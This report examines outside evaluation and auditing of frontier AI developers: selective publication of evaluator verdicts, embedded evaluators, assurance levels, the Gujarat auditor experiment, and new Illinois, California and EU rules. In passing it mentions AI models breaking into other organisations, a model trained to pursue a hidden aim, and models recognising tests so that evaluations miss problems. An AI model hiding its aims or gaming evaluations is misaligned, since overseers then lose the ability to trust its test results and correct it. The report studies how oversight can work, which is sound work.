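| Evaluators who approve | Chance of this if the claim is true | Chance of this if the claim is false | Belief if the public sees all three verdicts |
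| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Two | 24.3% | 2.7% | 90% |
| One | 2.7% | 24.3% | 10% |
| None | 0.1% | 72.9% | 0.1% |

Suppose the company publishes one favourable report and keeps the other two private, whatever their verdicts. It can do this if at least one evaluator approves, which happens for 99.9% of true claims and about 27% of false ones. The likelihood ratio is about 3.7, so people who know about the selection should raise their belief in the claim to 79%. People who think the company hired only one evaluator will raise it to 90%. If the company hired ten evaluators and published one favourable report, about 65% of false claims would win at least one approval, and people who knew this should raise their belief to only 61%.

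The calculation assumes that the evaluators make their mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same misleading data from the developer, they would approve the same false claims, and hiring more of them would not give a false claim more chances to be approved. One published approval would then be worth the full 90%, but publishing all three would add nothing. Real evaluators' mistakes are probably partly independent.

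Naming evaluators before they start makes this kind of selection much harder. If readers know that three evaluators are at work and only one report appears, they can ask what happened to the other two. OpenAI named all four of its evaluators, and Apollo has said it will publish two reports, so people would notice if one were missing. Anthropic can block a report by SecureBio, but the public knows that a review is under way. A gap in Goodfire's work would be harder to notice, because Goodfire has promised to publish what it learns but has not said which questions it will answer.

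A company can also choose what evaluators may examine or publish before the work begins. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so readers would never see a problem confined to those models. METR could publish everything it finds in one training run and still leave readers with a false impression if the problem was in another. Nothing suggests that OpenAI chose that run because it expected a good result. The run is a sensible one to examine because it is the company's largest so far.

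### The comparison with bank examiners

CNBC reports that critics compare the current system to asking the biggest banks to protect the public from a financial crisis. Banking also has the closest precedent for embedded evaluators. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US regulator, stations examiners at the largest national banks, where they work all year among the people they supervise.

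Bank examiners do similar daily work to METR's staff at Anthropic, but they have far stronger legal powers. Federal law lets them look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and obstructing them is a crime. If they find something wrong, the regulator can order the bank to stop, fine it or remove its executives. METR's staff have none of these powers. They can ask for a document, and if Anthropic refuses, they can tell the public so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that control over a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back", and evaluators can't require a developer to do that.

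Banks pay for their own supervision through fees to the regulator, so a payment like Anthropic's to Accenture does not necessarily make an evaluator dependent. It matters more whether the company can take its money elsewhere. Some lenders could, and in 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal regulator with a reputation for leniency. Congress abolished that office after the financial crisis. An AI developer can change evaluators much more easily than Countrywide changed regulators. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an evaluator might ask after an unfavourable report, "Is my business going to dry up?"

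Bank examiners keep their findings secret, including the rating they give each bank. Customers can accept this because the regulator can act on the rating and insurance covers most deposits. Embedded evaluators can put pressure on a developer mainly by publishing, so a redaction that would hardly matter in a bank examination can remove most of an AI evaluation's effect.

Regulators' examiners have sometimes failed to press a company hard enough even when they had legal powers and a desk in its building. Employees of Wells Fargo opened millions of accounts that customers may not have authorised, in a scandal that became national news in 2016. The regulator's own review the following year found that its examiners had known of about 700 whistleblower complaints by January 2010 and had not properly investigated the cause. Evaluators who share an office with a developer's staff for years could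 fail in the same way, and they would have no superiors with legal powers to step in.

### Findings published by the end of November

As of 23 November, METR had listed no publication from its embedded team at Anthropic. It had published in October its review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report, and in November its study of faster AI research, but both came from separate work. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in the post reproduced by ETV Bharat that the November study began well before the embedded programme. METR was also investigating the incidents in which Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations, according to Tom's Guide, and had not published its findings.

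It is too early to conclude much from this. The embedded team had been in place for less than six weeks as of the date of METR's list, and METR and Redwood took ten weeks after their summer pilot to publish even a summary. If OpenAI's new evaluators started when they signed, Transluce would finish around the end of December and Apollo in mid-March 2027.

Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from the November study, so it is worth checking whether the first embedded report has similar redactions. A description of how AI speeds up research is not customer data or legally privileged information, and only some of it would concern model architecture. Anthropic may argue that other grounds for redaction apply, since the press accounts give these categories only as examples. If it removes the same kind of evidence from the embedded team's report, METR will be free to object in public.

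## Mandatory audits and legal liability

METR's embedded staff cannot make Anthropic hand over evidence that it wants to withhold. A law requiring audits could give outsiders that power, but auditors also need standards to audit against, and AI safety has few.

### What an audit adds to an evaluation

An evaluator can investigate whatever seems important and report it in any form, while an auditor has to determine whether a company met a predetermined standard, in specified parts of its business, over a specified period. The auditor gives the answer as an opinion in a set form. A financial auditor, for example, can conclude that a company's accounts are fair, fair apart from a named problem, or not fair, or that there was too little evidence to decide. A company without a clean opinion may break the terms of its loans or lose its stock exchange listing.

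METR's May 2026 review accepted Anthropic's rating but not the evidence Anthropic gave for it, which shows why the set form of audit opinions matters. If METR had been auditing Anthropic's report against a rule that published evidence must support the rating, it could not have given a clean opinion, and few people would have thought that METR simply agreed.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the fullest proposal for such audits. Miles Brundage used to lead policy research at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, a non-profit that promotes AI auditing. His co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and an AI insurance firm. Many of them therefore work for organisations that would gain business or influence from the proposal, but they also know better than most people what goes wrong in evaluations now.

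Under one proposal, auditors would use non-public information to verify a developer's claims and to judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft or tampering, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots.

Their most useful argument is that the auditor should examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one model can give a false impression of the developer. A company has many versions of its models, and the public one may be the safest. Staff may loosen a filter or give the model a new tool the week after the audit. Combining parts that are safe separately may create a dangerous system. Good protection on the public service is little use if a thief can copy the model weights from a badly guarded training system. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, Greenblatt estimates that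 an audit of the one publicly available model would have missed about 95% of the agents' activity.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be. They acknowledge that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | What the audit could establish | What it could not establish | Rough cost |
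| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months. Auditors query several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off, and see a little internal information. | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; hidden training runs; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
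| AAL-2, moderate | Months. Auditors get partial access to the inner workings of key systems, safety documents, samples of logs, computing records and staff interviews. | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; failures to follow policy in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; long-running concealment; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years. Auditors get full access to all models, continuous monitoring and authority to examine any decision. | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs; changes that undermine earlier findings | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
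| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Several independent teams inspect hardware and make unannounced visits. | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced. In January 2026 they thought AAL-1 was already achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year. They guessed that the two higher levels might be possible in 2027 with heavy investment in the technology.

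The level reflects how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude at AAL-3, with great confidence, that a developer's safeguards are terrible. At AAL-1, the auditor takes much of what the company says on trust. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and checks that the model it examined is the one the public uses. At either of these two levels, auditors can find honest mistakes but probably won't catch fraud.

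Some direct evidence suggests that deeper access helps. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. Four teams is a tiny sample, and Anthropic designed the exercise, but the result is what we would expect from the teams' levels of access.

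Two other rules in the proposal would change developers' incentives. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do. An audit opinion should also lapse when the company changes something the opinion depended on. Otherwise, a developer could keep advertising an audit of a model it has since changed.

### An auditor who might approve anything

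The careful checker in the earlier example approved 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, so its approval raised a reader's belief from 50% to 90%. Suppose there is a 30% chance that this checker has come to serve the company and will approve every claim. Overall, it would approve a true claim 93% of the time (30% + 0.9 × 70%) and a false one 37% of the time (30% + 0.1 × 70%). The likelihood ratio falls from 9 to about 2.5, so approval would raise belief from 50% to only about 72%.

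| Chance that the auditor approves anything | Belief after approval (from 50%) | Belief after refusal (from 50%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 90% | 10% |
| 10% | 83% | 10% |
| 30% | 72% | 10% |
| 50% | 63% | 10% |
| 100% | 50% | Never refuses |

A captured auditor approves every claim, so the risk of capture makes approvals much less informative but leaves refusals as informative as before. Greater skill makes up for little of this loss. If an auditor would otherwise approve 99% of true claims and only 1% of false ones, but has the same 30% chance of being captured, their approval raises belief in a claim to just 76%. These figures are again invented, and nobody knows the real chance of capture for any AI evaluator.

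The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the energy company Enron's accounts before Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Andersen had earned about $25 million from the audit and $27 million from other work for Enron. Congress responded to the collapse by creating a board to oversee the auditors of public companies, and Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. But companies continued to choose and pay their own auditors. The best evidence on what happens when this arrangement changes comes from textile factories in India.

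### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plants chose and paid their auditors. The rules required auditors to have scientific qualifications and get a new certificate every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator strike off anyone who filed false reports. The regulator, the auditors and the plants nevertheless all agreed that the reports were unreliable, and an audit often cost less than taking the measurements in it would have.

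*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of a different system, run with the regulator on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 plants under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones. They randomly assigned an auditor to each plant under the new rules and paid these auditors the same fee from a central pool. The fee was 45,000 rupees (about $900), while plants under the old rules reported paying an average of 24,000. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate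 quarter got 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution. Back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of the particulate readings as just below the limit, when only 19% were, presumably because readings just below the limit attract less attention than very low ones. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

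The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more truthfully for the plants under the new rules, where lying no longer helped them get business. The improvement therefore can't be due only to better firms joining the scheme.

The results also give a rough idea of how informative an auditor's approval was, assuming that auditors never failed a reading that was really within the limit. Under the old rules, about 56% of readings were within the limit and auditors passed nearly 85%, so a reading that passed had a 66% chance of really being within it. Under the new rules, that chance was about 92%. The likelihood ratio of an approval rose from about 1.5, the same as for the lenient checker in the earlier example, to about 7.

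Plants under the new rules also polluted less, with emissions averaging 0.21 standard deviations below those of plants under the old rules about six months after the last audit visits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the worst polluters, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, and in the year before the study about one plant in ten had its water or electricity cut off at least once. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, so the size of the effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on honesty.

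Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without back-checks, for instance, an auditor could collect the higher fee and still invent the numbers.

### What AI audits could copy

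Random assignment and central payment would be the simplest to write into law. A regulator could charge every large developer a fee, put the money in a common fund and assign each one an auditor. Brundage and colleagues list such a fund and payment by insurers among several ways to pay auditors, but don't recommend one. They call for urgent research, with progress by the end of 2026.

A regulator could also copy the back-checks by having another team repeat a random sample of an auditor's tests with the same access. A method proposed by the economist David Rahman might suit AI even better. He suggests checking monitors by secretly changing the thing they monitor and seeing whether they report it. Anthropic's exercise with the hidden aim was close to this. A regulator could plant a known fault in a test model, or a forged entry in a set of logs, and base part of the auditor's pay on finding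 it.

However, AI audits differ greatly from those in Gujarat. Two competent people who measure the same chimney will get similar numbers, whereas two AI evaluators might both miss that a model recognises their tests. Repeating an audit would expose a lazy or dishonest auditor, but not a problem that the whole field misses. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside assessment of frontier AI. Assigning auditors at random would therefore often mean choosing between two or three organisations that expect to assess the same developer again.

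Gujarat's plants also had a numerical limit that somebody else had set. AI developers mostly write their own.

### What the laws require

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, is the first US law to require outside audits of AI developers, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The governor signed it in early July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the audit requirement starts a year later.

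| | Illinois, SB 315 | California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is covered | Large frontier developers, with annual revenue above $500 million | AI auditors and the systems they assess; SB 813 itself makes no developer get an audit | Companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, with extra duties for models posing systemic risk |
| Who chooses and pays the auditor | The developer hires one every year | The company that wants an audit | The European Commission can test a model itself or appoint experts; developers hire the evaluators that the code of practice calls for |
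| What the public sees | A summary and a redacted audit report within 30 days | The state's standards and its register of auditors | Little; full reports go to officials |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | None solely for missing a standard; auditors can lose their registration | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; the Commission can also order a model off the market |
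| Start | Audits from 1 January 2028 | SB 813's commission due by 1 July 2027; start of AB 1405's register not reported | Commission's powers from 2 August 2026 |

The Illinois revenue threshold and penalties come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The publication rule comes from a summary by Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments.

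Illinois auditors will get better access than most voluntary evaluators have had. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that developers must give them everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents, though under the developer's security and confidentiality rules. Another law firm, DLA Piper (2026), says the auditor's report must describe where the developer has and has not complied, and make recommendations.

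Cooley (2026), also a law firm, presents the act as a shift from asking companies to document their risk management to making them show that it works as intended. This somewhat overstates what the law requires. The auditor has to decide whether the developer "substantially complied" with the rules on safety frameworks, but developers still write the frameworks. If a company promised little and kept its promises, an honest auditor would have to pass it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and it could still have received a good report on the framework that remained.

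According to Carahsoft, the auditor also may not have a financial interest in the developer. This would presumably stop an auditor from owning the company's shares. It does not remove the hope of being hired again, which caused the harm in Gujarat.

Developers had some influence on the text of Illinois's AI accountability bill. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic, Republican senators, Secure AI and the state's emergency agency. The amendments clarified who may audit and how companies can protect proprietary information, and lawmakers also moved a start date from 2027 to 2028. Lawmakers routinely consult the companies they regulate, and Anthropic has campaigned for independent evaluation. Private citizens cannot sue under the act, so enforcement depends on the state's attorney general.

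California's laws mainly concern AI auditors. The governor signed two bills, AB 1405 and SB 813, in September 2026, according to CIO Dive. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets requirements for their independence and integrity. The California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's *AB 1405* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, describes minimum standards for any AI audit that a state law requires. SB 813 creates the commission that will decide what AI auditors should check. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls this a first-in-the-nation framework.

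The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analyses the bill as it stood in June. The commission's seven members would include two from businesses that develop or use AI, an academic, representatives of civil society and workers, the attorney general and the head of the state's accountancy board. They would write a minimum standard for complying with the law and a stricter one for systems that go well beyond it. The best auditors could qualify to assess systems against the stricter standard. This could eventually provide a standard that the audited company didn't write, which Illinois lacks. Technology trade associations opposed the bill, and its sponsor was Fathom, where one of Brundage's co-authors works.

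The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since August it has been able to demand documents from developers, evaluate their models and seek access to source code. It can fine a developer for giving it misleading information, even if nobody believed the information. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, or 500 times the highest penalty in Illinois. But the Commission's evaluations aren't regular audits. Companies that signed the code of practice must also get outside evaluations, though Brundage and colleagues note that this depends on whether they can find qualified evaluators.

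The federal FRONTIER Act is only a proposal, so developers have no duties under it. A federal law could override state laws, as some of the industry's political groups want, and its details would then matter more than the laws Illinois and California have passed.

The California committee quotes a plan for regulation that Anthropic published in June. Developers would have to engage an independent evaluator, show it their unredacted risk reports and most capable models, and let the evaluator publish any disagreements. But the developer would apparently still choose the evaluator. In an accompanying essay, Amodei compared AI models to aircraft and wrote that the government should be able to block or reverse a release that fails high safety standards. Illinois does not let an audit block or reverse a release.

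### Lawsuits, insurers and investigators

A false safety claim can cost a developer money even if the public ignores it. Since Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, for example, investors who lose money because of a materially false statement in its share filing have been able to sue without having to prove that the company meant to mislead them. Its lawyers therefore have a reason to insist on admissions like the one about gaps in its monitoring, even if its marketing staff would rather leave them out.

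People who suffer harm can also sue. A court can then order the company to produce internal emails and test results that voluntary evaluators cannot demand, and lawyers for both sides can question witnesses under oath. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that he had misused the product.

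Liability is weakest for the largest risks because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $10 billion, so the threat of lawsuits gives it a tenth of the incentive it should have to prevent the disaster. The legal economist Steven Shavell described this problem in 1986. Liability also doesn't work if the disaster kills most people, because nobody will be left to sue.

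The fear of lawsuits can also discourage honesty. If an audit records a fault that the developer hasn't fixed, people suing the developer can use it as evidence, so a developer may prefer an auditor who asks narrow questions. Lawmakers could offer audited companies some protection in court. An early version of SB 813 did this, but the June version did not. Brundage and colleagues warn that broad protection in exchange for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off. They also worry that auditors, who have far less money than developers, might turn down the riskiest systems for fear of being sued. They suggest protecting auditors who act in good faith and follow good practice, while making sure that someone remains liable.

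Insurers have a more direct interest in the truth. An insurer that covers a developer for a $500 million loss expects to pay out $5 million a year if the yearly chance of that loss is 1%, and $15 million if it is 3%. If an audit can distinguish the safer developer from the riskier one, the safer one can save about $10 million a year on its premium. An insurer that relies on a lenient auditor will lose money, so Brundage and colleagues think insurers might be good at choosing and paying auditors. But some insurers have begun to exclude AI harm from their coverage altogether, and none has data on how often AI causes a catastrophe. Brundage and colleagues concede that insurance suits ordinary failures in use better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

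Regulators can investigate a company's public statements before anyone is injured. In 2019, Facebook, now Meta, agreed to pay $5 billion after the US Federal Trade Commission accused it of deceiving users about their privacy, in breach of a 2012 order. Facebook neither admitted nor denied most of the allegations. An AI company that misdescribes its safeguards to customers could face a similar case, though investigators would have to show that a vague word like "low" was misleading.

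### Whether audits only produce comfort

The Facebook case is also a warning about audits. The 2012 order required the company to hire an independent assessor to review its privacy programme every two years. PricewaterhouseCoopers reviewed the programme for the two years to February 2017 and concluded that its privacy controls were working effectively, although Facebook had learned during that period that Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data.

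In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, examined how auditing had spread through British public life, from hospitals to universities. He argued that auditors often cannot judge the work itself, so they check whether the organisation has a system for checking its own work. Organisations respond by producing records that auditors can inspect. The audit then becomes a ritual that reassures outsiders while the work continues much as before. When something goes wrong, people seldom conclude that auditing has failed and usually ask for more of it.

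His objection fits Illinois well, because the auditor there will check whether a company followed its own safety framework. A developer could have complete minutes, release forms and test logs even if its models had learned to recognise the tests, in which case the results might not be reliable.

The best reply to Power is the Gujarat experiment. Audits there were close to an empty ritual until someone checked the measurements, and then plants polluted less. This suggests that audits provide more than comfort when auditors examine the thing itself, somebody checks the auditors, and a bad result has consequences for the company. Brundage and colleagues partly share Power's worry. They warn against "a checkbox exercise" and want auditors to repeat tests and interview staff about what happens in practice. But nobody can yet measure a model's hidden aims as a technician measures smoke, so the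 Gujarat evidence applies better to the parts of AI safety that people can measure, such as whether a company ran a promised test or protected its model weights.

Onora O'Neill, whose lectures distinguished trust from trustworthiness, argued that detailed targets and constant inspection can damage the work they are supposed to protect. Professionals start to serve the inspectors instead of their patients or pupils, and the public may trust professionals less after seeing them treated with so much suspicion.

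Similarly, researchers at an AI developer might stop writing down their doubts if they know that an auditor or a court may read every message. The company would then lose an early warning. Preparing documents also takes time away from safety research.

O'Neill was mainly defending doctors, teachers and other professionals who already had recognised duties to the people they served. AI developers don't have that tradition, and only 15% of Americans trust them to make decisions about AI, so an audit has little trust to destroy. O'Neill also supported "intelligent" accountability, in which independent people with enough time and experience judge the substance of the work and explain what they find. METR's long, argumentative reviews are closer to this than a certificate would be, but they are also harder to read.

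### Who explains an audit

Almost nobody outside the field will read an audit of an AI developer, and most people will hear only that the company passed. That will probably impress them, since Knoll and Matthes found that quality seals persuade better than celebrities. After an AAL-1 audit that found nothing in three weeks, a company could easily advertise itself as "independently verified as safe". Stating the audit's level won't help, because few customers will know that there are three higher levels.

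Brundage and colleagues suggest that the company could publish a summary and the auditor could attest that it is fair. But a fair summary can still give the good news first and mention only in its last paragraph that the auditor never saw the internal models. It would be better for the auditor to write the summary and for the company to publish its reply separately. Brundage and colleagues also suggest a public website showing each developer's policies, auditor and latest conclusions, which would help journalists notice when an opinion had lapsed. As a small precaution, California's SB 813, as it stood in June, requires the commission to state prominently that its standards are not an endorsement of any AI system.

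Some audit findings need little explanation. The California committee recalls that American Airlines ran a flight-booking program for travel agents, and that an audit in the 1980s found that the program listed the company's own flights first even when they were longer or more expensive. The airline's president defended the practice, but the finding was easy to understand. A finding that a company skipped a test it had promised to run is almost as clear. A conclusion that a model is unlikely to have concealed its aims is harder to understand, and most readers will need somebody to explain how the auditor reached it and what would have changed the auditor's mind.

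The auditor is the obvious person to explain an audit to the public, but may have signed away the right to discuss the evidence. A regulator has seen more than the public but may not want to admit that it approved a weak standard. Journalists and outside researchers are freer to criticise, but will usually have only the redacted version. Whoever explains the audit should at least be able to say in plain language what the auditor was asked, what the company kept back, who chose and paid the auditor, and what happens if the findings are bad.
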